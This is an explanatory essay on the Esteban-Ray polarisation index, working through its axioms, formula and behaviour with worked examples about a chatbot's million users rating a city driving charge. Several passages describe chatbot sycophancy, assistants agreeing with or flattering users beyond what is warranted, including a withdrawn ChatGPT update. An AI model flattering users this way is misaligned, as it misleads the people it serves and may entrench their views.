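# The Esteban-Ray polarisation index and the opinions of chatbot users

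## The question and the terms it needs

The Esteban-Ray index measures how polarised a population is with a single number. It rises when people form a few large groups whose members are similar to each other and far from everyone else. The economists Joan Esteban and Debraj Ray developed it in the early 1990s, with income as their main example. They argued that such a number could help to predict social conflict, and other researchers later applied a special case of it to ethnic conflict, as Esteban and Ray recount in *Comparing Polarization Measures* (2010). The index also works for anything else that has positions and distances between them, including opinions.

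That makes it a candidate for answering a newer question about chatbots. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, put ChatGPT's weekly users at a billion by 2026 and describe a widespread fear that such assistants validate each user's existing views and so push people towards more extreme versions of them. If this happens to users on both sides of an issue, a single chatbot could split its users into two camps. Whether the index could show this depends first on what "split" means.

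### A million users and one policy

Suppose that a million people use the same assistant for a year. Together they are its user base, whether or not they know of each other. In January, a survey asks them all to rate one policy, such as a charge for driving into the city centre, on a scale from 1 (strongly against) to 10 (strongly in favour). A bar chart of their answers shows the opinion distribution, which is the share of the population that holds each position. For simplicity, suppose the distribution starts out even, with 100,000 people at each position.

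Saying that the assistant polarised these users means that by December they have gathered into large, separate camps with few people left in between, and that they would not have done so without the assistant. Four other outcomes are easy to mistake for this.

Users could all move the same way. If every user shifts one step towards support, the row of bars slides to the right, except that those already at 10 stay there. An assistant that did this would have enormous influence, perhaps enough to swing a referendum, but its users would disagree with each other about as much as before. Users could also converge, so that everyone ends the year at 5 or 6. The assistant would have influenced them in this case too, but they would be left with very little disagreement.

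The remaining two outcomes do not show up in the bars. A user who was hesitantly at 3 in January may be firmly at 3 in December. If a million users changed in this way, the opinion distribution would be identical, although they might be much harder to persuade. Only a separate question about how sure they are would reveal the change. Users may also come to dislike people on the other side more while their own views on the charge stay the same. *Have Americans' Social Attitudes Become More Polarized?* (DiMaggio, Evans and Bryson, 1996) makes a similar distinction when it excludes incivility and defines polarisation by how much people disagree, not by how they express it.

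### Why spread is not polarisation

The obvious way to put a number on division is to measure spread, meaning how far apart two randomly chosen people stand on average. In the even row of bars the answer is 3.3 steps. (Terms vary. Bramson, Grim and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Polarization*, who separate nine meanings of "polarisation", call this kind of measure dispersion and keep "spread" for the distance between the two most extreme people.)

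The first example in Esteban and Ray's 1994 paper, *On the Measurement of Polarization*, shows how measures of spread can miss polarisation. They invite the reader to think of the positions as opinions on a political issue. Suppose a million people are spread evenly across positions 1 to 10. Then everyone from 1 to 5 moves to 3, and everyone from 6 to 10 moves to 8. The average distance between two people falls from 3.3 steps to 2.5, and the distance between the most extreme people falls from nine steps to five. By either measure the population has become less divided. Yet it had no camps before the move, and now it has two, each of half a million people, with nobody between them.

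In the example, the people at the ends became more moderate while the people in the middle moved away from it. Gathering of this kind always pulls neighbours together, so spread falls. It differs from ordinary convergence in where people gather. Esteban and Ray point out that concentration around one centre lowers both inequality and polarisation, whereas concentration around several poles can raise polarisation even as it lowers inequality.

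A sceptic could reply that a population without extremists is less polarised than one with them, and the reply has some force. DiMaggio and colleagues treat dispersion and bimodality (the clustering of opinion around two separate peaks) as two dimensions of polarisation. Dispersed opinion makes a centrist consensus harder to maintain, and separate peaks make conflict more likely. On their account, the move to 3 and 8 reduces the first danger and increases the second. Esteban and Ray's verdict that polarisation has risen depends on a further judgement that polarisation is a matter of groups, and that isolated individuals contribute almost nothing to it, however extreme they are.

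Counting peaks is not enough either. DiMaggio and colleagues track bimodality with kurtosis, a measure of a distribution's shape that falls as the bars flatten out and further as they separate into two peaks. Kurtosis would reflect the move to 3 and 8. But it has the same value for a population split between 5 and 6, who barely disagree, as for one split between 1 and 10, so DiMaggio and colleagues also report variance, a measure of spread. The Esteban-Ray index combines the size of groups and the distance between them in one number.

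Esteban and Ray distinguish measures of polarisation proper, which allow for any number of poles, from measures of bipolarisation, which use the median as a dividing line and track movement towards two poles. Their own index is of the first kind, so it could also rise if users gathered at three or four positions. A claim that users form two opposed camps therefore requires checking the bars as well as the index.

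### Extremity, parties and feelings

Research on chatbots and opinion often reports other quantities, and each of them can part company with polarisation.

Attitude extremity is the distance of one person's opinion from the midpoint of the scale. The midpoint here is 5.5, so a user at 1 has an extremity of 4.5 and a user at 6 has an extremity of 0.5. Average extremity over the user base does not show which side of the midpoint each person is on. If all million users are at 10, it reaches its maximum although nobody disagrees. DiMaggio and colleagues make the same complaint about counting extreme answers, which does not distinguish two camps from a consensus at one end.

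The partisan gap is the difference between the average opinions of two parties' supporters. If each party has the support of half the people in every bar in January, both averages are 5.5 and the gap is zero. If people then change party but not opinion, until everyone from 1 to 5 backs one party and everyone from 6 to 10 backs the other, the averages become 3 and 8. The gap is now five steps, although the bars are unchanged. Political scientists call this party sorting, and they disagree about its significance. Mehlhaff, in *Mass Polarization across Time and Space*, counts it as polarisation because each party has become more alike inside. He notes that the political scientist Morris Fiorina dismissed the widening gap between American parties as unimportant because it came mostly from sorting. This dispute doesn't affect an index computed from opinions alone, because the calculation doesn't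 use party labels.

Given the sorted population, the table compares five possible distributions of the million users' opinions at the end of the year.

| Where the users stand | Average distance between two users | Average attitude extremity | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly on 1 to 10 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Half at 3, half at 8 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Half at 5, half at 6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Half at 1, half at 10 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 9 |
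| Everyone at 10 | 0 | 4.5 | 0 |

The second row has two camps where the first has none, yet spread is lower and the other two measures are unchanged. When camps form at the far ends, as in the fourth row, all three measures rise, and it hardly matters which one a researcher picks. But all three can miss camps that form only part of the way out.

Affective polarisation is how much more warmly people feel towards their own political side than towards the other. In *Affect, Not Ideology*, Iyengar, Sood and Lelkes proposed it as an alternative to definitions based on policy views. They built it on the older idea of social distance, roughly how close a relationship a person would accept with a member of another group. Surveys commonly measure affective polarisation with a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100. Someone who gives their own party 80 and the other party 20 has a difference of 60, whatever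 they think about driving charges.

Opinion on a single policy also doesn't show whether the people who agree on it agree on other issues. DiMaggio and colleagues imagine a world in which everyone takes an extreme position on every issue but picks a side by coin flip. Each issue would look as polarised as possible, but people who agreed on one would be split on the next, and the likely result would be gridlock rather than civil strife. The fear about chatbots is usually of camps that persist from issue to issue, and an index value for one opinion scale cannot confirm that such camps exist.

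### Why one assistant might affect users differently

If an assistant gave everyone the same answer and everyone interpreted it the same way, it might move its users together but would have little power to divide them. In practice, people interpret the same answer differently because they tend to read new information in favour of what they already believe. Two features of chatbots also make the answers themselves differ.

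Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter the user. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) defines it broadly as agreement even where it is not warranted. Researchers have looked for it in chatbots' assent to false statements, approval of what a user did in a quarrel, and support for the political views a user already holds. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a week-old ChatGPT update that it described in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* as "overly flattering or agreeable".

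A sycophantic assistant agrees with every user, so it gives opposite answers to users who disagree with each other. The user at 3 hears the case against the driving charge and the user at 8 hears the case for it. It is not obvious how this would change the distribution of opinions. The two users might move outwards, to 2 and 9. They might stay where they are and grow more certain, or they might discount the agreement as flattery.

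Personalisation means changing an assistant's answers according to what it knows or infers about the user. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, distinguish a memory-based form, which draws on earlier conversations, from a survey-based form, which draws on information the user supplied in advance. Personalisation need not involve flattery. An assistant might explain the driving charge to a commuter in terms of journey times and to a shopkeeper in terms of deliveries, and the two could form different opinions without hearing anything false. Personalisation could also reduce division, if the assistant used what it knew about a user to find the opposing argument they would take most seriously.

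Sycophancy and personalisation can also combine. A sycophantic assistant without memory needs some hint of the user's view in the current conversation, while one with memory may already have stored that view. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) lists excessive agreement with the user's opinions and a narrowing of the information the model offers among the risks of giving a model personal context.

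### Describing a split and explaining it

Whether the user base is polarised is a descriptive question, and the distribution of opinions on a given date is enough to answer it. DiMaggio and colleagues distinguish polarisation as a state, or how opposed opinions are at one moment, from polarisation as a process, or how that opposition grows. An assistant whose users come from a divided country will have a divided user base on its first day, so a high index value in December is hard to interpret without the value from January.

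Two surveys of the user base cannot establish whether the assistant caused a rise in polarisation between them. An election campaign during the year might have split users and non-users alike. The membership of the user base might also have changed. If 200,000 people from the middle of the scale cancel their accounts and 200,000 from the two ends sign up, the distribution shifts towards the ends although nobody has changed their mind. The comparison can also miss an effect. If the index stays flat all year, but the same people would have moved closer together without the assistant, then the assistant has kept them apart and the surveys show no change.

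The assistant's effect is the difference between these people's year with it and the year they would have had without it. Nobody can observe the year without it, but an experiment can approximate it. Conlon and Schwardmann asked participants which way they were leaning on a decision, then randomly assigned them to chat with an AI or to decide without one. They say that AI makes choices *diverge* if it leaves people who leaned in opposite directions further apart than they would have been with no chat, and *converge* if it leaves them closer together. If people drift apart because they had longer to think, the group without a chat can drift too, so that drift is not counted as an effect of the AI.

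Even this careful definition compares the averages of two groups. In Esteban and Ray's example, the people who leaned against averaged 3 both before and after their opinions clustered, and the people who leaned in favour averaged 8 both times. An experiment that measured only divergence would find no effect, even though the middle of the scale had emptied.

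## How the Esteban-Ray index is built and what its two-group form measures

A measure needs a term for how many people share the same position to detect clustering that leaves each side's average unchanged. Esteban and Ray get that term by starting with what one person feels towards another and adding up those feelings across the population.

### From one pair of people to a whole population

In the model, the antagonism one user feels towards another depends on alienation and identification. Alienation grows with the distance between their positions, which is five steps for a user at 3 and another at 8. Identification is a sense of belonging that grows with the number of people who share the first user's position. The two combine into "effective antagonism", which is zero if either is missing. The five-step distance adds almost nothing to polarisation if the first user is alone at 3, but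 a great deal if half a million others are also there.

Polarisation is the sum of effective antagonism over all pairs of people. Everyone at one position feels the same towards everyone at another, so the sum can run over positions instead of individuals:

P = K × Σᵢ Σⱼ sᵢ^(1+α) × sⱼ × |yᵢ − yⱼ|

P is the index. The two Σ signs mean that i and j each run over every position that somebody holds, and the results are added up. sᵢ is the share of the population at position i, yᵢ is that position's place on the scale, and |yᵢ − yⱼ| is the distance between positions i and j. K can be any positive constant. It only sets the units, and it equals 1 in all the examples below.

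The 1 in the exponent on sᵢ counts the people at position i, each of whom feels the antagonism, and alpha (α) sets how much the size of their group adds to what each of them feels. sⱼ counts the people they feel it towards. The sum covers each pair of groups twice, once from each side, because a member of a large group feels more antagonism towards a member of a small group than the other way round.

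If a million users are spread evenly over the ten positions, each position has a share of 0.1, and the index is 0.33 at an alpha of 1. If half of them move to position 3 and half to position 8, the index rises to 1.25. It rises even though the average distance between two people falls, because each person now shares a position with five times as many others.

### What alpha does

When alpha is zero, identification drops out and P is the average distance between two randomly chosen people, which is a measure of inequality. Dividing it by twice the average position gives the Gini coefficient, the most familiar measure of income inequality. As alpha rises, group size counts for more. The table gives the index for four of the distributions from the previous section.

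| Where the users stand | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly on 1 to 10 | 3.3 | 1.04 | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| Half at 3, half at 8 | 2.5 | 1.77 | 1.25 | 0.82 |
| Half at 5, half at 6 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Half at 1, half at 10 | 4.5 | 3.18 | 2.25 | 1.48 |

Only numbers in the same column are comparable, because raising a share to a higher power makes every entry smaller. When alpha is zero, the even row scores as more polarised than the camps at 3 and 8. The order reverses once alpha passes about 0.17, so a small amount of identification is enough to give the ranking Esteban and Ray wanted.

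The right-hand column shows a less desirable reversal. When alpha is above about 1.17, a population split between 5 and 6 scores as more polarised than one spread over the whole scale, even though its two halves barely disagree. Choosing a high alpha means treating unity within camps as more important than the distance between them. Most empirical papers avoid extreme values of alpha. Crespo and Raventós-Pujol (2025), in *Revisiting the Measurement of Polarization*, describe an alpha of 1 as standard.

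### The axioms

A formula that gives the desired answer in one example could still be arbitrary. In their 1994 paper, *On the Measurement of Polarization*, Esteban and Ray therefore start with axioms, which are judgements about when polarisation rises, and look for formulas that satisfy all of them. Each of the first three axioms describes a change that makes three groups look more like two. The numbers in the pictures are in hundreds of thousands of users.

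Axiom 1 covers a large group at one end and two small groups of equal size, close together and far from the large one. If the two small groups merge at their midpoint, polarisation rises.

```
Position   1   2   3   4   5   6   7   8   9  10
Before     6   .   .   .   .   .   2   .   2   .
After      6   .   .   .   .   .   .   4   .   .
```

The average distance between two people falls here from 3.52 steps to 3.36, but the index at an alpha of 1 rises from 1.38 to 1.68.

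Axiom 2 describes a large group at one end, a smaller group at the other, and a third group between them, nearer to the smaller end group. If the third group moves even closer to the smaller end group, polarisation rises.

```
Position   1   2   3   4   5   6   7   8   9  10
Before     5   .   .   .   .   .   2   .   .   3
After      5   .   .   .   .   .   .   2   .   3
```

The index rises from 1.59 to 1.63. The increase is small because the third group moves closer to one set of people as it moves away from another. The index rises only because the set it moves away from has more people.

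Axiom 3 starts with two equal groups at the ends and a third exactly halfway between them. If people leave the middle group in equal numbers for the two ends, polarisation rises.

```
Position   1   2   3   4   5   6   7   8   9  10
Before     3   .   .   .   4   .   .   .   3   .
After      4   .   .   .   2   .   .   .   4   .
```

The index goes from 1.10 to 1.41.

Most people would probably accept Axiom 3 without argument. Axiom 1 is more contentious because it implies that people can become more polarised by becoming more alike. Some evidence suggests that this intuition is widely shared. In *Polarization and the Decline of the Middle Class*, Foster and Wolfson (1992) cite an international survey in which college students judged transfers of income from a richer person to a poorer one on the same side of the median. Such a transfer brings the two closer together and, by economists' definition,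 reduces inequality, but an overwhelming majority of the students thought it increased "inequality". Foster and Wolfson suggest that the everyday idea of inequality may be closer to what economists call polarisation.

### Why the axioms leave one formula

The main theorem of the 1994 paper is that, of all the indices that add up effective antagonism over pairs, only the formula above, with alpha greater than 0 and at most about 1.6, satisfies Axioms 1 to 3 and a condition on population size. This condition requires that multiplying two populations by the same number does not reverse their ranking. The proof is easiest to follow by looking at how each requirement constrains the antagonism that one person feels.

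The population-size condition determines the role of group size. If doubling a group raised its members' antagonism by a larger factor towards distant people than towards near ones, two populations could be equally polarised before every group doubled but not afterwards. To rule this out, size and distance must enter the index as separate factors that are multiplied together. The only size factor that meets the condition and never falls as groups grow is group size raised to a power, called alpha.

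Axiom 1 requires α to be positive. When two small groups merge, each member belongs to a group twice as large, so identification grows by a factor of 2^α. If α were zero, this factor would be 1, and the merger would only remove the small distance between the two groups.

Axioms 1 and 2 together require alienation to grow linearly with distance, which is why plain distance appears in the formula. In Axiom 2, the moving group becomes more alienated from the large group far away and less alienated from the small group nearby. Polarisation has to rise even when these two groups are almost the same size, so an extra step must add at least as much alienation at long range as at short range. This means alienation cannot grow more slowly as distance increases. In Axiom 1, when the merging groups are vanishingly small, their own identification is negligible, and almost all that matters is how alienated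 the large group is from them. For the merger to raise polarisation, the large group's alienation from the halfway point must be at least the average of its alienation from the two original points, so alienation cannot grow faster as distance increases either.

Axiom 3 sets the upper limit on alpha. Suppose 600,000 users are in the middle and 200,000 are at each end, and 20,000 move from the middle to each end. At an alpha of 1, the index rises by about 5 per cent. At an alpha of 2, it falls by about 4 per cent, because the large middle group contributed most of the antagonism and its remaining members now identify less strongly. For any alpha above roughly 1.6, such a move lowers the index for some group sizes.

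Esteban and Ray added a fourth axiom, which raises the lower limit on α to 1. The version in their 2010 comparison has a large group in the middle, a slightly smaller one at one end and a tiny one at the other end. The axiom says that polarisation should not fall if people move from the tiny group to the larger end group. Each move raises polarisation by strengthening the larger end group against the middle group, and this increase is proportional to (1+α) times the middle group's size. Each move also lowers polarisation, because the larger end group loses an opponent at the far end. On the same scale, this decrease is twice the larger end group's size, since the far end is twice as distant as the middle. The two big groups are almost equal in size, so the increase offsets the decrease only if 1+α is at least 2.

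Alpha therefore lies between 1 and 1.6. For continuous distributions, the basic axioms in Duclos, Esteban and Ray's *Polarization* (2004) allow alphas from 0.25 to 1, so the same extra axiom leaves only 1. This is a better reason to use an alpha of 1 than convenient arithmetic.

Kawada, Nakamura and Sunada (2018), in *A characterization of the Esteban–Ray polarization measures*, found a counterexample to the theorem as first stated and restored the result by strengthening Axiom 1. Crespo and Raventós-Pujol found a deeper problem in the step that rules out alienation rising at an increasing rate with distance. That step assumes that groups can be arbitrarily small, as if people were infinitely divisible. If no group can be smaller than one person, Axiom 1 requires only that alpha is above zero, and the other axioms also permit squared distance or a measure that grows exponentially with distance.

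When two equal camps of opinion move from 3 and 8 to 1 and 10, the index rises by 80 per cent if it uses plain distance and more than triples if it uses squared distance. Both versions satisfy the axioms as Crespo and Raventós-Pujol restate them, so the researcher has to decide how much worse a nine-step gap is than a five-step gap.

### Two groups

If everyone stands at one of two positions, the formula becomes short. Let p be the share of people at the first position, 1−p the share at the second, and d the distance between them. Nobody is at any distance from their own group, so only two terms remain: the first group's antagonism towards the second, p^(1+α) × (1−p) × d, and the second group's towards the first, (1−p)^(1+α) × p × d. Taking out what they have in common gives the two-group form:

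P = p(1−p) × [p^α + (1−p)^α] × d

At an alpha of 1, the square bracket contains p + (1−p), which is always 1, so the formula simplifies to p(1−p)d. An even split gives 0.25d, a 70/30 split 0.21d and a 90/10 split 0.09d. For camps at 3 and 8, where d is 5, these come to 1.25, 1.05 and 0.45. A moderate imbalance therefore lowers the index only slightly, while a 90/10 split gives about a third of the polarisation of an even split.

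The bracket captures how strongly people identify with their own camp, so when it disappears, identification no longer affects the total. In the 70/30 case, members of the larger camp contribute 0.735 to the total and members of the smaller one 0.315. If the larger camp grows, its members identify more strongly and those of the smaller camp less strongly, and the two changes in the bracket cancel exactly. The remaining term, p(1−p)d, is half the average distance between two randomly chosen people. So for populations that consist of two points, the Esteban-Ray index with its standard alpha gives the same ranking as average distance, which is a measure of spread.

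Other values of alpha give modestly different results here. A 90/10 split has 36 per cent of the polarisation of an even split when alpha is 1, 32 per cent when it is 0.5 and 47 per cent when it is 1.6.

The index is therefore better than spread for comparing populations that have gathered to different degrees, but this advantage is lost if the two-group form is applied to averages. If a researcher sorts users into those against the charge and those in favour, and uses the gap between the two sides' averages as d in p(1−p)d, the even row gives averages of 3 and 8 and a result of 1.25. The result is still 1.25 after everyone has gathered at 3 and 8, whereas the full index, computed over all ten positions, rises from 0.33 to 1.25. The two-group form is valid only if the members of each camp hold the same position, so using it on averages assumes the clustering that the researcher wants to find.

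Two equal groups at the ends of the scale are also the most polarised population possible, a theorem Esteban and Ray stated in 1994. In any distribution, moving the outermost groups to the ends of the scale raises the index because it takes them further from everyone else. Sliding any group between them changes the index linearly until that group reaches a neighbour, so at least one of the two directions does not lower the index. When the group merges with its neighbour, identification jumps and so does the index. Repeating this empties the middle and leaves two groups at the ends. For every permitted alpha, the two-group form is then highest when the groups are equal in size.

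On the ten-point scale with an alpha of 1, the maximum is 2.25. Dividing by it puts the index on a scale from 0 to 1. The even row then scores 0.15 and the camps at 3 and 8 score 0.56. Unequal group sizes can lower the index substantially. If 90 per cent of users are at 10 and 10 per cent at 1, the index is 0.81 before this division, well below the 1.25 of an even split between 3 and 8. An assistant that won most of its users over to one extreme could therefore make them more radical but less polarised.

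### Polarisation and bipolarisation

Economists use the word "bipolarisation" for median-based measures, which have a separate history from the Esteban-Ray index and its two-group form. *Fleshing out the olive* (2021), a paper on income distribution, describes the work of Esteban and Ray as an independent strand of the literature. It notes that the founding paper of the median-based strand, by the economists James Foster and Michael Wolfson, appeared in 1992 but was not published in a journal until 2010.

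Foster and Wolfson wanted to know whether the middle class was shrinking. Earlier researchers had counted the households with incomes in some band around the median. In the United States, one of them put 28.2 per cent of households between 75 and 125 per cent of the median in 1967, but only 23.7 per cent in 1983. Another used a band from 60 to 225 per cent. Foster and Wolfson objected that any such band is arbitrary and looked for a measure without one. Wolfson's version of 1994 is:

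W = (μ/m) × [1/2 − L − G/2]

Here μ is the mean income, m the median, L the share of all income that goes to the poorer half of the population, and G the Gini coefficient. Foster and Wolfson show that, apart from a factor of two, W is the inequality between the richer and the poorer half minus the inequality within the halves, rescaled by μ/m. W rises when the gap between the halves widens or when incomes within each half become more equal. On their scale, which gives values twice as large as W, polarisation in the United States rose from 0.156 in 1979 to 0.180 in 1988, while in Canada it fell from 0.148 in 1981 to 0.143 in 1988.

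Because this measure subtracts inequality within the halves, it also rises when opinions gather at 3 and 8, with W going from 0.08 for the even row to 0.11 for the two camps. Its weakness for opinions is that it divides by the median, so W can change when the scale is reversed. If 70 per cent of users are at 3 and 30 per cent at 8, the median is 3 and W is 0.225/3, or 0.075. If the survey question is reversed, so that 1 means strongly in favour and 10 strongly against, the same people with the same views are at 8 and 3. The median is then 8, and W drops to 0.225/8, or 0.028.

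Wang and Tsui (2000), in *Polarization Orderings and New Classes of Polarization Indices*, derived another measure in this family, which has the same problem. It takes each person's distance from the median as a fraction of the median, raises it to a power of at most 1, and averages the results. Esteban and Ray give the example of three people at 0, 1 and 4, with the power set to 1. The measure is 4/3, but if the scale is flipped, so that the three are at 0, 3 and 4, the measure falls to 4/9.

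Such a change can be reasonable for income, because zero income is a real zero and a gap of a given size means more where the typical person is poor. Dividing by the median also makes the currency irrelevant. An opinion scale has no natural zero at either end, and which end gets the low numbers depends on how the question is worded. Esteban and Ray say that invariance to flipping the scale has "particular force" for variables such as political positions, though they do not make it an axiom. Their index has this property because flipping a scale leaves all the distances and group sizes unchanged.

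Multiplying W by the median fixes this by removing the division, and the result for the 70/30 population is 0.225 whichever way the question's scale runs. But the median always splits a population in half, even when the camps are unequal. In the 70/30 population the dividing line falls inside the larger camp, so the "upper half" contains everyone at 8 and many people at 3, and the index treats the differences between these two groups as disagreement within one side.

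The two families also differ when more than two camps form. Suppose people are spread evenly from 0 to 12, then draw together around 2, 6 and 10. Each cluster holds a third of them and is two steps wide. With the power again set to 1, Wang and Tsui's measure falls from 0.50 to 0.47 because the people around 6 have moved closer to the median. The Esteban-Ray index rises because clusters have formed. The fall makes sense in income research on the middle class. The Esteban-Ray index is more useful to a researcher who doesn't know in advance how many camps an assistant's users might form, because it responds to all of them.

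Both families treat the step from 3 to 4 as equal to the step from 9 to 10. Income units justify this, but an opinion rating scale may not. One of Foster and Wolfson's comparisons partly solves this problem. It tests whether, for every possible group around the median person, one population needs a wider range of positions to contain the group than another does. If the two populations have the same median, stretching the scale does not change the result as long as the positions stay in order. However, many pairs of populations cannot be ranked this way, and the comparison detects people moving away from the middle but not the formation of tighter camps.

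### Conflict and the foundations of the index

Giving a few large groups a higher score than many small ones makes most sense given what the index was meant to capture. Esteban and Ray quote the political scientist Donald Horowitz, who observed in 1985 that a society with few groupings has fewer divisions than a fragmented one, but that those divisions run through the whole society and leave the government little room to placate one group without antagonising another. Measures of inequality do not capture this, and neither do measures of ethnic diversity, which keep rising as a population breaks into more groups.

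The version that researchers have applied to ethnic conflict sets alpha at 1 and treats any two different groups as equally far apart. With two groups it equals 4p(1−p), the same two-group form scaled to reach 1 at an even split. Esteban and Ray also built a model in which groups decide strategically how hard to fight, and derived a measure of polarisation from the resulting level of conflict. This gives the index a theoretical basis outside the axioms, but the model concerns groups that can act together, unlike users of an assistant who never meet.

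Before applying any axiom, Esteban and Ray assume that polarisation is a sum over pairs of people, in which each person's antagonism depends only on the size of their own group and the distance to the other person. They call this assumption "a bit of a black-box", say the same of the corresponding assumption behind Wang and Tsui's measure, and leave it to others to break either into simpler statements. They use identification and alienation to motivate their assumption, but they do not regard this as a substitute for deriving it. The theorem therefore picks out a formula within a class that they chose. Someone who believes that antagonism also depends on the size of the *opposing* group, for instance because a large opponent is more threatening, has a reason to reject that class, and the axioms do not address this objection.

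They are also cautious about using one characteristic to define the groups and another to measure the distance between them. In their example, natives and immigrants compete for the same jobs, so similar incomes may make relations worse. An index that treats income differences as alienation would then show less alienation when there is more. The same caution applies to a study that grouped chatbot users by party and measured distance by their opinions on the driving charge. Two parties whose supporters agree about the charge may still be bitterly opposed. The 1994 axioms use a single scale for both purposes, so they don't establish what the resulting number would mean.

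## How the index responds when opinions move

Ratings of a single policy avoid that problem, because one scale defines both the groups and the distances between them. A researcher who computes the index in January and again in December still needs to know which changes of opinion would raise or lower it. The examples below use a scale from 0 (strongly against the driving charge) to 10 (strongly in favour), with alpha and K both equal to 1.

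### Changes that leave the index where it was

Suppose half the users are at 3 and half at 7, which gives an index of 0.25 × 4, or 1.00. If the assistant moves every user two steps towards support, the camps end up at 5 and 9. They are still four steps apart, so the index stays at 1.00. Aranda, Díaz and colleagues (2026) prove the same property for a rival measure in *Minimal Effort to Consensus (MEC) polarization measure*. Their measure defines polarisation as the least effort needed to bring everyone to one position. They consider the property desirable because a shared shift doesn't change people's positions relative to each other.

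The ends of the scale create an exception. If users are spread evenly from 1 to 10 and everyone moves up a step except those already at 10, the number of users at 10 doubles. The average distance between two people falls from 3.3 steps to 3.1, yet the index rises from 0.33 to 0.38 because the group at 10 is larger. Some of those people might have moved further on a longer scale. A general drift towards support can therefore look like a small rise in polarisation.

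The index also does not depend on who holds which opinion. If 100,000 users move from 3 to 7 while another 100,000 move from 7 to 3, a fifth of the user base has changed sides but the index is the same. With 70 per cent of users at 3 and 30 per cent at 7, the index is 0.84. It is still 0.84 if the percentages are reversed, although the charge would now win a referendum it would previously have lost. The reversal would change the average opinion, but researchers could detect the equal swap only by surveying the same individuals before and after it.

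### Why a move to the extremes can lower the index

In another example, half the users again start at 3 and half at 7, and the assistant makes their opinions more extreme, moving them to 1 and 9. If everyone moves at the same pace, the distance between the camps grows from four steps to eight and the index rises steadily from 1.00 to 2.00.

But people are unlikely to respond to a chatbot in unison. Suppose instead that users make the two-step move one after another, in equal numbers on each side. When a third have moved, positions 1, 3, 7 and 9 hold 1/6, 1/3, 1/3 and 1/6 of the population. The contributions of the two groups on the left are:

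- Position 1: (1/6)² × (1/3 × 2 + 1/3 × 6 + 1/6 × 8) = 0.11
- Position 3: (1/3)² × (1/6 × 2 + 1/3 × 4 + 1/6 × 6) = 0.30

The groups on the right contribute the same amounts, so the index is about 0.81. It has fallen by almost a fifth, even though nobody has become more moderate and a third of users have become more extreme. For any share t of users who have moved, the formula simplifies to:

P = 1 − t + t² + t³

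Duclos and colleagues show how to split the index into parts that explain the fall. The index equals the average distance between two people multiplied by average identification, with a correction for whether people in large groups are also furthest from everyone else. When alpha is 1, average identification is the share of the population at a typical user's position.

| Share of users who have moved | Average distance | Average identification | Index |
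|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| One third | 3.11 | 0.28 | 0.81 |
| One half | 3.50 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| About 62% | 3.71 | 0.26 | 1.00 |
| All | 4.00 | 0.50 | 2.00 |

Distance grows throughout, but identification nearly halves at first because the two groups of half a million split into four smaller ones, whose members identify less strongly with their group. Identification recovers only as the last users leave 3 and 7. The index is lowest when a third of users have moved and does not regain its starting value until about 62 per cent have, so a survey taken before then would record a fall in polarisation.

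Esteban and Ray give a general condition for this dip. Let D be the distance between the two original camps and d the length of the step outwards. If the groups have little internal spread, the index starts to fall whenever

d < (1 + α) × D / 2

At an alpha of 1 the right-hand side is D, so the index dips whenever the step d is shorter than the gap D that already separates the camps. That is the case here, where d is 2 and D is 4. If the camps started at 4 and 6 and users jumped straight to 1 and 9, the step would be longer than the gap and the index would rise from the first user onwards. The index therefore rises at once when users suddenly adopt extreme views, but it can fall when opinions move apart through the small shifts one would expect from conversations with an assistant.

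Esteban and Ray know about the dip and defend it. When the first people move, two groups become four, and Esteban and Ray think this fragmentation "may well reduce tensions" because the deep division between the two blocs becomes less sharp. They say that a measure might reasonably have this property, but that it should not be an axiom. Median-based measures cannot have it, since they rise whenever people move away from the median. In the same example, Wang and Tsui's measure, with its power set to 1, rises steadily from 0.4 to 0.8.

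Aranda and colleagues also find a dip in their own measure when it gives large groups more than proportional weight. They start with 40 people at 0.25 and 60 at 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, then move people from 0.75 to 1. With both of the measure's exponents set to 2, polarisation stays below its initial level until about 17 people have moved, and is two-thirds above that level once all 60 have.

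The strength of the defence depends on what the groups do. If opponents of the driving charge must organise a campaign, a quarrel between those who want it abolished and those who want it halved could weaken them, and tension might really fall. The defence is weaker for users who answer a survey, because they have nothing to organise. The formula assumes that people at different positions feel no kinship at all, which is hard to believe of users at 1 and 3, who would vote the same way.

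The same assumption matters for undecided users. Suppose a quarter of a population is at each end of the scale and half is in the exact centre. Aranda and colleagues think polarisation should rise if a few people in the centre move slightly to either side. But on the 0 to 10 scale, if a tenth of the population moves from 5 to 4 and another tenth from 5 to 6, the index falls from 1.25 to 0.93. An assistant could cause this kind of movement by slightly pushing hesitant users in whichever direction they already leaned.

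### How the choice of groups changes the result

The index dips from 1.00 to 0.81 because it counts users at 1 and users at 3 as separate groups. A researcher could instead divide users into opponents and supporters, according to their side of the midpoint, and place each group at its average. Each group always contains half the users, so identification stays constant. The averages move from 3 and 7 to 2 and 8 when half the users have moved, and to 1 and 9 when all have. The index rises steadily, from 1.0 to 1.5 to 2.0.

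Like the two-group form applied to averages, this version leaves out disagreement within a side. It gives 1.5 both when half the users have moved and when everyone on one side is at 2 and everyone on the other is at 8. The full index gives 0.875 in the first case and 1.5 in the second.

Another common approach is to cut the scale into bins and treat everyone in a bin as holding the opinion at its middle. *A Formal Model for Polarization under Confirmation Bias in Social Networks* (Alvim, Amorim and colleagues, 2021) does this with five equal bins, from "strongly against" to "strongly in favour". On the 0 to 10 scale their midpoints are 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, so five bins reproduce the dip exactly. With three equal bins, 1 and 3 fall into the same bin, as do 7 and 9, so the index never changes.

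| Share of users who have moved | Each position, or five bins | Two sides at their averages | Three bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.67 |
| One third | 0.81 | 1.33 | 1.67 |
| One half | 0.875 | 1.50 | 1.67 |
| All | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.67 |

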